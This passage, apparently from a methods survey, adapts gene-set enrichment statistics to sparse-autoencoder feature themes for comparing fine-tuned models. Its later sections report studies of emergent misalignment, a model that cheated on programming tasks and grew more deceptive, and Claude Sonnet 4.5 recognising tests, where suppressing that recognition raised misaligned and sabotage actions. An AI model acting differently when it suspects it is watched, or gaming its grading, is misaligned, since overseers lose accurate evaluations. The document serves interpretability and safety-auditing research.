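| Legal disclaimers | 11 | 19 | 0.09 |
| All three | 34 | 68 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
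| Harm topics | 15 | 45 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Legal disclaimers and harm topics | 26 | 64 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |

The method favors refusal alone over both themes by a factor of about 17 million. Legal disclaimers has 18 features that refusal doesn't, so adding it would explain the two that changed but also predict changes in the 16 that didn't. If eight of the 18 had changed, the method would favor keeping both themes. So it can keep a theme that overlaps with another if that theme has enough evidence of its own.

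The ranking is more trustworthy than the enormous odds, because the odds are calculated as if errors were independent across features, which isn't true of fragments of a single split feature. With 50 themes there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, so software samples them rather than listing them all. While sampling, Ontologizer 3 estimates α, β and *p* from the data, and it reports the share of samples in which each set was on.

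To test MGSA, Ramlow and colleagues built artificial gene lists from a few randomly chosen Gene Ontology terms plus unrelated genes. Both MGSA and the ordinary test found most of the chosen terms. More than 80 percent of the terms that MGSA reported had been chosen, compared with less than 10 percent for the ordinary test. That gap probably exaggerates MGSA's benefit, because the simulation resembles the method's assumptions, as Ramlow and colleagues acknowledge, and because it counts a near-duplicate of a chosen term as an error. Bauer and colleagues reported precision of up to 95 percent in their own simulations, but at a recall of only 20 percent.

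MGSA also has trouble with exact duplicates. If the catalog contains three identical refusal sets, any one of them explains the list equally well. With the settings above, each would have a probability of about 0.35, so none would pass the cutoff of 0.5 that Ramlow and colleagues used, and the strongest theme would disappear from the report. Merging nearly identical sets beforehand is safer.

### Drawing the overlaps, or asking a language model to thin the list

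Enrichment Map, an add-on for the network program Cytoscape, removes nothing. It draws each significant set as a node and links the sets that overlap, so a reader sees clusters instead of a long list. Two common measures of overlap are

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad C = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

The Jaccard index *J* is 0.21 for refusal and legal disclaimers and 0.19 for refusal and harm topics. The overlap coefficient *C* is 0.4 for both pairs. With a cutoff of 0.3, the map would show three separate themes under *J* and a connected group under *C*. The overlap coefficient is better at detecting a small set inside a large one, since a set of 10 inside a set of 100 has a *C* of 1 but a *J* of only 0.1. The map is a good first step, but it can't show which theme in a cluster is responsible for the others.

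A newer option is to let a language model shorten the list. *Knowledge-guided contextual gene set analysis with large language models* (Wang, Day and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the changed genes into clusters, runs an ordinary enrichment test on each cluster, and has GPT-4o pick the pathway that best fits the aims of the study. On 102 published gene lists, the system returned an average of 15 pathways per list, while the standard tools Enrichr and g:Profiler returned 107 and 683. Its results also agreed better with the functions reported in the original studies.

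This comparison favored the new system because only it received a description of each study. The description could also steer it toward what the study's authors expected to find, so a researcher looking for unexpected effects of fine-tuning shouldn't tell the language model what the fine-tuning was for.

### The leading edge: which features produced the result

A report should list each significant set's leading edge, the members that produce its GSEA score, because two themes with the same score can have very different support. For a negative score, these are the members from the lowest point of the running sum onward. If the analysis counts changed features instead, the report should list the set's changed members.

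Suppose two themes each have 20 features and an average *t* score of 1.5. In the first, ten features score 3 and the rest score 0. In the second, one feature scores 30 and the rest score 0. Removing the top feature from each theme lowers the first average to 1.42 and the second to zero. The second result may be real and important, but it is a finding about one feature, so the report should use that feature's label instead of the theme's name. Ten features with nearly the same direction are also suspect, because they may be fragments of one split feature.

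Comparing leading edges shows duplication more clearly than comparing whole sets. The refusal set contains only 12 of the 30 features in the legal disclaimers set, but nine of the 11 that changed. It also contains 11 of the 15 changed features in the harm topics set. Counting how many themes each feature supports helps too. Wang, Day and colleagues point out that the gene *TP53* appears in many cancer pathways, including some with little relevance to the cancer in question. A general feature for danger could similarly appear in many safety themes.

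Features do not have to pass a test individually to be in a leading edge, and even a random set has one, so some features will be there by chance. Each feature's change score and uncertainty should therefore appear next to its label.

### How well language models name gene sets

After merging, each group needs a name, and researchers increasingly ask a language model to propose it. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*. They gave five models the genes from Gene Ontology terms but withheld the terms' accepted names. Each model had to write a short analysis, propose a name and rate its confidence from 0 to 1. If the genes had nothing in common, the model was supposed to answer "system of unrelated proteins" with a confidence of 0.

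A separate language model measured how similar each proposed name was to the curated one. GPT-4 did well on 73 percent of 1,000 terms. For 60 percent, its name was more similar to the curated name than 95 percent of all the names in the catalog were. For the other 13 percent, its name matched a broader concept. For example, GPT-4 proposed "lipid metabolism and trafficking" for "negative regulation of triglyceride catabolic process".

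That example kept the topic but lost the direction. The paper's five worst matches also all involved terms beginning with "negative regulation of". They come from only three terms, so this may be a coincidence. But the same error would be serious in a theme, for example if a group of features about declining to give medical advice were named "medical advice".

Hu and colleagues then replaced half or all of the genes in each set with random ones:

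| Model | Response to random sets |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Declined to name 87 percent |
| GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct | Less confident than for real sets, but still falsely confident |
| Llama 2 70B | No significant drop in confidence |

GPT-4 gave 96 percent of the real sets at least medium confidence, so its confidence was informative. These models date from 2023, and the rates may be very different for current ones. The rates also depend on the prompt. In *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o with a modified prompt that asked for up to five functions per set. Its average confidence was 0.75 for real sets and 0.69 for completely random ones, a difference that is nearly useless for telling them apart.

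### Checking names against evidence

Later systems test the name instead of relying on the model's confidence. In *GeneAgent*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 propose a name and an explanation and split them into separate claims. It then looked up the genes in 18 databases and revised whatever the databases contradicted. Of 15,903 claims, the system judged 84 percent supported and 8 percent refuted, and it reached no clear verdict on most of the rest. The names improved only slightly. On the Gene Ontology sets, their average similarity to the curated names rose from 0.689 to 0.705.

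Tan and colleagues test proposed names statistically. They embed the name and a description of every gene, then check whether the set's genes are closer to the name than other genes are. A name passes if the difference is significant and not negligibly small. For real sets, 83.2 percent of the proposed names passed. The rate fell to 43.2 percent when half the genes were random and to 6.4 percent when all of them were.

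The same test would work with feature labels in place of gene descriptions, but only for some sets. If a language model built the set by sorting labels, the labels will already be close to the name, so passing the test proves nothing. The test is more informative for sets built from co-activation or from features that changed together, though it still can't detect a wrong label. Features also have no equivalent of the 18 databases. The closest substitute is to give a second model the theme's name and have it predict which unseen passages will activate the theme's features.

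### Giving the naming model random feature sets

Hu and colleagues' experiment suggests a control that any model-diffing study could run cheaply:

1. For each real theme, draw random sets of the same size from the background, with similar firing rates.
2. Draw more random sets from the changed features only.
3. Mix these with the real themes and give them all to the naming model, with the same prompt and explicit permission to decline.
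4. Report how often the model confidently named each kind of set.

Step 2 matters because even random groups of changed features may have something in common. If random groups are named as confidently as the themes, grouping the features into themes has added little.

The reliability of a confident name also depends on what share of the candidate sets are coherent. Suppose a model confidently names 96 percent of coherent sets and 13 percent of random ones, roughly as GPT-4 did. If half the candidates are coherent, 88 percent of the confident names belong to coherent sets. If only a tenth are coherent, 45 percent do. Measuring the error rate also takes more than a handful of random sets. If a model names none of 20 random sets, its true rate of naming them could still be as high as 14 percent. If it names none of 100, the rate could be as high as 3 percent.

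### Good label scores don't prove meaningful features

A theme's name depends on the labels of its features. Researchers usually score a label by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score shows that a feature reflects something the model learned, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained dictionaries on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

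Features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A label such as "the word 'court'" can be perfectly accurate in a network that has learned nothing, because the pattern is already in the text. The average score therefore doesn't distinguish features for words from features for ideas.

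In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and made part of the dictionary random instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Labels for this dictionary had an average accuracy of 0.87 (0.88 in the detailed results), compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary and 0.5 for guessing.

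This dictionary was less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 left plenty of room to learn. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, could also change. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

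Automatic labels have a reasonable defense. A score of 0.9 means the label predicts well where the feature is active, whether or not the model learned the feature. If a feature reliably responds to apologies, a change in its activation on the same text is evidence that the model now processes apologies differently, even if the feature's direction is partly random. The scores can also detect meaningless features. Heap and colleagues got results near chance when they replaced each token's input with fresh random noise, and the scores separated trained from random networks better in small models. Without automatic labels, tens of thousands of features would usually go unlabeled.

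The scores can't show what a feature does, so Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look at which words each feature makes more likely, as Bloom and Lin did. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of words. Switching off such a feature nearly always affected its top word more than switching off a comparable feature without a coherent group. It would be useful to know whether the features in a refusal theme promote words of refusal or only respond to requests that a model might refuse. A feature that promotes no clear group of words may still matter, since it can affect later computation in other ways.

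### What to record for each theme

A name and a p-value aren't enough for someone else to judge a theme. A fuller entry for the invented refusal theme might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | "Declining requests, increased", with the naming model, its prompt and how often it named random sets |
| Members | All 40 features and their labels, with the 28 changed ones marked, and the overlaps with legal disclaimers and harm topics |
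| Effect size | 70 percent of members changed, compared with 10 percent of the background; average rise of 0.4 standard deviations |
| Uncertainty | 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 0.5 across prompts; one training run; average rise of 0.05 in a control fine-tune |
| Background | The 4,000 features that fired on the study's prompts, with the dictionary's name and version |
| Examples | Passages where the members rose, including weak activations as well as the strongest |
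| Counterexamples | The 12 members that didn't change, refusals that activated no member, and harmless passages where the members rose |

Counterexamples take the most work, because automatic labeling usually doesn't supply them. One way to find them is to collect a few hundred refusals and a few hundred ordinary answers without looking at the features, then read the cases where the theme's score is wrong. If the members rise just as much when the model agrees to a dangerous request, "harmful requests" would be a more accurate name than "refusal".

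## Testing whether a theme predicts behavior

Even a well-supported theme describes only the model's features, so its link to behavior has to be tested. If the features in a refusal theme became more active, the model may refuse more often, or it may only be detecting more requests that it could refuse. A researcher can check whether the theme predicts behavior on new prompts, or change the features and see whether the behavior changes too. Researchers can also test the method itself by planting a known difference in a model and checking whether the analysis recovers it.

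### Predictions that could fail

A useful prediction specifies in advance which behavior will change, in which direction and on which kind of prompt. For the invented refusal theme, both models could answer 400 new borderline requests, and graders who don't know which model wrote each answer could mark the refusals. Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses 50 requests that the base model answered, and answers 10 that the base model refused. If fine-tuning had no effect, these 60 changes would split about evenly. A split of 50 to 10 is 5.2 standard errors from an even split.

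That confirms that the model refuses more, but someone might have guessed this from the training data. A harder test is to predict which prompts the model will start refusing. Suppose the researcher picks the 100 prompts on which the theme's features rose most. By chance, they would include 12.5 of the 50 new refusals on average. If they include 20, the p-value is about 0.01. The researcher must measure the features on the prompt alone, because in the answer they may be responding to the words of the refusal.

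The test should also compare the prediction with a simpler baseline, in which a language model predicts the new refusals from the prompts and a description of the fine-tuning. If the baseline does equally well, the features have added nothing to the prediction.

### MNEME and the importance of a baseline

Kassem and colleagues built MNEME to predict the side effects of fine-tuning and unlearning. It trains a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text, uses latent scaling to find features that became stronger or weaker, and has a language model label them. It does not use the fine-tuning data. They compared MNEME with a "naive" baseline, which was GPT-4o's guess about which categories the training would affect, and with a baseline that chose categories at random.

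| What the method had to predict | MNEME's accuracy | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam subjects that got worse after unlearning hazardous knowledge (three models) | 92 to 98 percent | Much lower | 47 percent |
| Exam subjects that got worse after training on insecure code | 92.2 percent | 46.2 percent | 50.0 percent |
| Harmful behavior after training on insecure code | 68.2 percent | 27.9 percent | 49.7 percent |
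| Harmful behavior after training for absolute obedience | 82.2 percent | 37.1 percent | 48.7 percent |
| Harmful behavior after harmless instruction training | 92.9 percent | 94.1 percent | 49.9 percent |

The last three rows are weaker evidence than they seem. The F1 scores that Kassem and colleagues report for MNEME and GPT-4o, which combine precision and recall, are consistent with a test in which every item was a positive case. A method that always answered "yes" would score 100 percent on such a test. The rows therefore show how many real side effects each method caught, but not whether it would have raised false alarms. The paper also gives two figures for emergent misalignment, 50 percent in the introduction and 68.2 percent in the results.

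The unlearning results are more informative, because a subject could either get worse or not. But the comparison lacks the simplest baseline, always giving the more common answer. If 80 percent of subjects were unaffected, always answering "unaffected" would be 80 percent accurate, while random guessing would be about 50 percent accurate. In the second row, MNEME's precision and recall imply that only about 18 percent of subjects got worse, so always answering "unaffected" would have been about 82 percent accurate. GPT-4o's figures in the same row imply that every subject got worse, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same test.

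### Steering a whole set

A correct prediction doesn't show that the features cause the behavior. Steering can test this. For a theme *S*, the researcher adds the directions of its features together, with a sign $\sigma_i$ of +1 for features that rose and −1 for features that fell, and pushes the activations *h* a fixed distance α along the result:

$$v_S = \sum_{i \in S} \sigma_i\, d_i, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, \frac{v_S}{\lVert v_S \rVert}$$

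Dividing by the length of $v_S$ makes the comparison with random sets fair. If *m* directions of length 1 have an average cosine of ρ̄ (after applying the signs), their sum has length

$$\lVert v_S \rVert = \sqrt{m\,(1 + (m-1)\,\bar\rho)}$$

The sum of 40 unit-length feature directions has a length of 14.0 if their average pairwise cosine is 0.1, as in a theme, and 6.3 if they are unrelated. If the researcher steered every feature by the same amount, the theme would therefore change the model's activations more than twice as much as a random set, and a larger effect on behavior would be weak evidence that the theme predicts it.

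The opposite test, ablation, removes what the features contribute:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here the random sets must match the theme in firing rate and typical strength, because removing features that never fire changes nothing. The full procedure is:

1. Draw 99 random sets of the same size and similar firing rates, preferably from the features that changed.
2. Steer with or ablate the theme and each random set on the same new prompts.
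3. Have a grader score the behavior and the coherence of the answers, without knowing which set was involved.
4. Count the random sets with an effect at least as large as the theme's, add one, and divide by 100. The result is the p-value.

Most published studies steer with one feature at a time. The experiment on bad medical advice ablated ten features together but had no random sets for comparison.

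### OpenAI's persona features

The best known of these studies is by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on nine sets of bad answers, eight of them advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance and one of them insecure code. The resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find out why, the researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the base model and narrowed it down in stages:

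1. They ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that no more than 10 percent of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

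The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several others relate to sarcasm. Steering toward these features made GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The toxic persona feature ranked 10th by increase in activation, and three sarcasm features ranked 31st, 55th and 89th. The other six ranked between 249th and 573rd. A list of the 200 features that changed most would have missed all six, so the size of a change is a poor guide to how much it matters.

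The toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. That is less impressive than it sounds, since the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features and had chosen the final ten for their effect on misalignment. Three other results are closer to real predictions:

- In models trained on a mixture of good and bad answers, the feature became more active when only 5 percent of the data was bad. The misalignment score was still zero at that point. It rose at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.
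- The feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests. The feature gave a useful warning, though "toxic persona" would have been a poor description of the problem.
- Steering the original model with the feature made the bad advice more probable under the model, and made almost all the good advice less probable. This suggests a way to screen training data before fine-tuning.

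An early warning is only useful if harmless training doesn't also trigger it. The medical-advice experiment gives reason for caution, because training on good advice, the control, also raised some misalignment features.

Wang and colleagues point out that theirs was an easy case because they already knew about the behavior, a grader could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They also repeated the ranking using only examples from the training data instead of the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature and the three sarcasm features still ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million, but two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000. Someone reading the labels from the top down might have noticed the pattern, but the steering stage still required a test for the behavior.

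### Random features from the same list

Steering can damage a model enough to produce bad answers, whatever the feature means. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) controlled for this well in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared each with a copy trained on good advice from the same field. From the 200 features that had increased most, they chose candidates for steering whose labels suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and similar themes. As a control, they also steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same lists.

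| | Selected by label | Random, from the same top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63 percent misaligned answers | 0.06 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22 percent | 0.06 percent |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28 percent | 0.20 percent |

These are averages over features, each measured at the strength that had the most effect while keeping incoherent answers to 10 percent or less. The selected features had a small advantage because the researchers tried additional strengths for promising ones. That could hardly explain such a large gap, so the labels clearly carried information about behavior.

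Even so, only 25 of the 126 selected features across all four models caused misalignment. In a theme made up of such features, about four in five would have no detectable effect, and the theme's average change in activation would be a poor predictor of behavior. As in the OpenAI study, the features that had changed most were not the most effective.

The features that caused misalignment most strongly were also not always the best ones to suppress. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering away from the top feature failed to realign the model in every field. Restoring a feature that fine-tuning had weakened sometimes worked better. After medical training, strengthening Llama's feature for claims about its role as an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. A theme can therefore matter because its features weakened, which is another reason to test decreases as well as increases.

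### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspicion of being tested

Anthropic applied similar methods to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model's 2025 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) compares an early post-training snapshot with the final model, using the same dictionary for both. During this training, the model had become more likely to say that a test scenario looked like a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether this suspicion also affected the model's behavior when the model didn't mention it.

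Four features that increased seemed relevant: "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". For one set of artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. Features hardly changed on ordinary documents and changed a lot on random chat questions, though mostly in response to the format of the conversation.

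The four features come from a longer list. Anthropic published the ten features that increased most on each of four misalignment tests, and these four fill 10 of the 40 places. Other features on the list represent word fragments, colons in data files and sexual roleplay. The sexual roleplay feature ranked first on the test about financial crimes. Anthropic did not test whether features about fake or fictional content were more common on the list than expected by chance. The artificial scenarios also closely resembled some used in training, so the features may have increased partly because the model had become familiar with such scenarios.

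Anthropic then inhibited 14 directions, one at a time, by steering away from them. They included the four features, six more about fiction, simulation and similar ideas, and four directions from contrasting prompts, such as "a fictional scenario" and "a real scenario". The main test had 100 scenarios:

| | Said it was being tested | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Over 80 percent | 0 percent |
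| One of the 14 directions inhibited | Less often in every case | 0 to 9 percent |
| One of ten random features, at the same strength | Smaller reductions | 0 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model | – | About 11 percent |

The largest effects are convincing. Eight misaligned actions in 100, compared with none, has a p-value of about 0.003, or 0.05 after correction for 14 directions. But most effects were between 0 and 5 percent, and three misaligned actions in 100, compared with none, has a p-value of 0.12. The random features show that steering of this strength doesn't usually cause misbehavior, but with only ten of them, even a direction with a larger effect than all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09, by the counting method above. Random features from the list of increases, like Vetter's, would have been a stricter control.

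The effect also depended on the test. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crimes. In longer simulated conversations, inhibiting "fake or suspicious content" made the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features.

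Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behavior without any steering. It collected 1,000 responses from the early snapshot, because the final model almost always said that it was being tested. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features distinguished misaligned from aligned responses only weakly better than chance, and even less well when measured on the prompt alone. So the features can influence behavior when steered strongly, but they explain little of why the model misbehaves in some cases and not others. Anthropic concludes that suspicion of being tested accounts for some, but not all, of the model's improvement over its predecessors.

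### What the 2026 system cards added

By 2026, Anthropic was also using features to monitor models during training. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from training and checked them for features related to deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and awareness of being tested. Choosing the themes in advance avoids the circularity of deriving them from whatever changed, but it can miss changes nobody thought to look for. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features for Claude Opus 4.6.

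The Mythos Preview card also suggests that a theme's name can mislead auditors about behavior. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the same summary, steering toward positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, while steering toward negative emotions made it take fewer. An auditor would probably have found a theme called "more positive emotion" reassuring.

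Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did. So far, this awareness has had only modest effects on behavior. The card's table of contents includes a section on evaluation awareness but none on comparing snapshots.

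### Reading the outputs instead

The simplest alternative to a feature analysis is to have a language model read what both models wrote and list the differences. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found larger differences with features, and used fewer tokens. In a comparison of several models, the feature method used 3.5 million tokens and the two language-model baselines used 25.3 and 27.5 million, mainly because the feature activations could be reused for each new comparison. When only two models were compared, the feature method used about half as many tokens as the baselines. It found, for example, that Grok-4 asked for clarification of ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

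*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* repeated the comparison with an improved baseline. It gave both methods two models' answers to the same 1,000 WildChat prompts.

The language-model method has Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences between each pair of answers. It groups similar differences by their embeddings, summarizes each group as a hypothesis such as "gives shorter answers", and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the group's differences point to. It drops a group if fewer than 65 percent of its differences point to the same model.

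The feature method passes each prompt and answer through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which of its dictionary's features fire during the answer. It selects the features that differ most in frequency between the two models, and Gemini relabels these and summarizes them as up to 40 hypotheses. The original version used only the answers and produced up to ten hypotheses.

A judge then read answers to 500 new prompts. It decided whether each hypothesis applied and, if so, to which answer, without knowing which model the hypothesis was about. This gives two scores for a hypothesis *h*:

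$$\text{frequency}(h) = \frac{\text{prompts where } h \text{ applies}}{\text{all prompts}}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{\text{prompts where } h \text{ picks the right model}}{\text{prompts where } h \text{ applies}}$$

The earlier study had in effect combined frequency and accuracy into one number, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that captures a rare but reliable difference, applying to 10 percent of prompts and always right, then scores 0.1. So does one that applies to every prompt but is right 55 percent of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss.

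Three other language models rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, from 1 to 5. The study also measured the acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the original 1,000 prompts. It compared three pairs of models: Qwen2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice, Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume a female user, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

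| Average score | Language-model method | Feature method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | Above 87 percent | Above 87 percent |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4 percent | 72.3 percent |
| Frequency, Gemma | 48.4 percent | 61.4 percent (15 hypotheses) |
| Interest, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, all three pairs | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

The language-model method usually had a higher acceptance rate too. Neither method was clearly better overall, except that the language model described differences at a more useful level. Only the language-model method found that the fine-tuned Qwen wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The feature method is poorly suited to finding this, and such a large gap distorts its counts. A feature that fires on one token in 500 would appear in 63 percent of answers with 496 tokens and in 13 percent of those with 68, even if nothing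 else had changed.

The researchers confirmed some findings without a judge. The newer Gemini version used tables in 13.9 percent of its answers, up from 0.7 percent, and mathematical formatting in 11.1 percent, up from 5.2 percent. They also looked into Gemma's trained assumption that the user is female, which both methods missed. The training had worked, since the assumption appeared in answers to questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal it. Even when the researchers sampled 200 answers to each of those prompts from both models, fewer than 7 percent of each model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models.

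### What feature themes have to offer

Feature themes require a trained dictionary, thousands of labels and the statistical corrections described in earlier sections. Given the results above, this work is justified only if the themes reveal something that a language model reading the outputs would miss, or reveal the same things with much less effort.

The comparison with simple baselines doesn't settle whether they can. Its feature method applied a third model's dictionary to the text and didn't use the activations of the two models being compared, so it tested features as a way of labeling text. The best argument for feature themes is that a model's own activations may reveal things its answers don't. The toxic persona feature rose before the misalignment score did, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5, features about fake content rose on prompts the model had not yet answered. Nobody has shown that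 a feature analysis would have found Gemma's hidden assumption, but trying to find it that way would be a good test.

A dictionary also covers far more possibilities than a language model will list. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used a dictionary of 61,521 labeled features, which form about 1.9 billion pairs. The researchers hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Feature co-occurrence recovered the combinations. A language model reading the same texts found some of them in only one of ten attempts, depending on the order of the texts. But testing more possibilities produces more false positives, so this advantage depends on correcting for multiple testing.

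A fair comparison would give both approaches the same budget and the same unseen prompts, then count the confirmed differences that only one of them found. It should include models whose differences rarely show in ordinary answers, because finding those differences is the most important test of feature themes.

### Why planted differences may be too easy

Planted differences make such contests possible because the right answer is known. But researchers usually plant them by training on a narrow set of examples, which leaves unusually strong traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* could identify the subject of the training from the first few tokens of unrelated text. The paper suggests that the models overfit to the narrow data, and reports that mixing in ordinary pretraining text largely removes the traces. It also warns that narrowly trained models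 may be unrealistic stand-ins for models trained more broadly, such as chatbots made from base models.

A method that finds a planted difference may be detecting the way researchers planted it. *The Model Organism Lottery* showed that some planted quirks are still hard to find, so success on one model organism is weak evidence of success on another. Even if a method finds ten out of ten planted differences, its true success rate on similar ones could be as low as 74 percent.

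Varying the difficulty makes the test more informative. A researcher could make the planted examples 100, 25, 5 and 1 percent of otherwise ordinary training data and record the percentage at which each method stops working. The mixtures in the OpenAI study are similar, except that the rest of the data consisted of good answers to the same kind of question. The series should also include models with nothing planted, to show how often a method reports a theme anyway.

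### How biologists test methods without knowing the answer

Biologists rarely know which gene sets a disease has truly changed, so they test analysis methods against approximate answers. In *A comparison of gene set analysis methods in terms of sensitivity, prioritization and specificity*, Tarca, Bhatti and Romero (2013) collected 42 data sets on diseases that each have their own gene set in a public catalog. In data on colorectal cancer, for example, a good method should give the colorectal cancer gene set a low p-value and a high rank. To measure false positives, they shuffled the diagnoses and counted the gene sets that were still significant.

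Most of the 16 methods ranked the disease's own gene set high, but the best methods for ranking were not the best for p-values, and four methods had high false positive rates. PADOG, one of the three methods with the best overall results, gives less weight to genes that belong to many sets. Tarca's group had developed PADOG, so independent confirmation would be useful. The same weighting would be easy to try on general features that appear in many themes.

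Using one target gene set per disease is a crude standard because other sets may also be relevant. *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* (2021) gave every gene set a relevance score for each disease and checked whether the relevant sets ranked near the top. Its recommendations depend on which null hypothesis the user wants to test. The relevance scores are based partly on how often publications mention a gene together with a disease, so they favor well-studied genes.

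Researchers could use existing fine-tunes with a known purpose, such as medical advice, refusal or programming, to build a similar benchmark for models. Suppose there are 20 fine-tunes, each with one matching theme among 50. A random ranking would put the matching theme at 25.5 on average, with a standard error of 3.2 across the 20 models, so an average rank below about 20 would be unlikely by chance. Control fine-tunes could replace the shuffled diagnoses.

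This benchmark would reward methods for finding the intended effects of training. It would penalize a method that ranked an unexpected side effect first, even though auditors mostly want to find such side effects. The benchmark would therefore need some models with side effects that other researchers had already confirmed in the models' behavior, such as the misalignment that follows training on insecure code.
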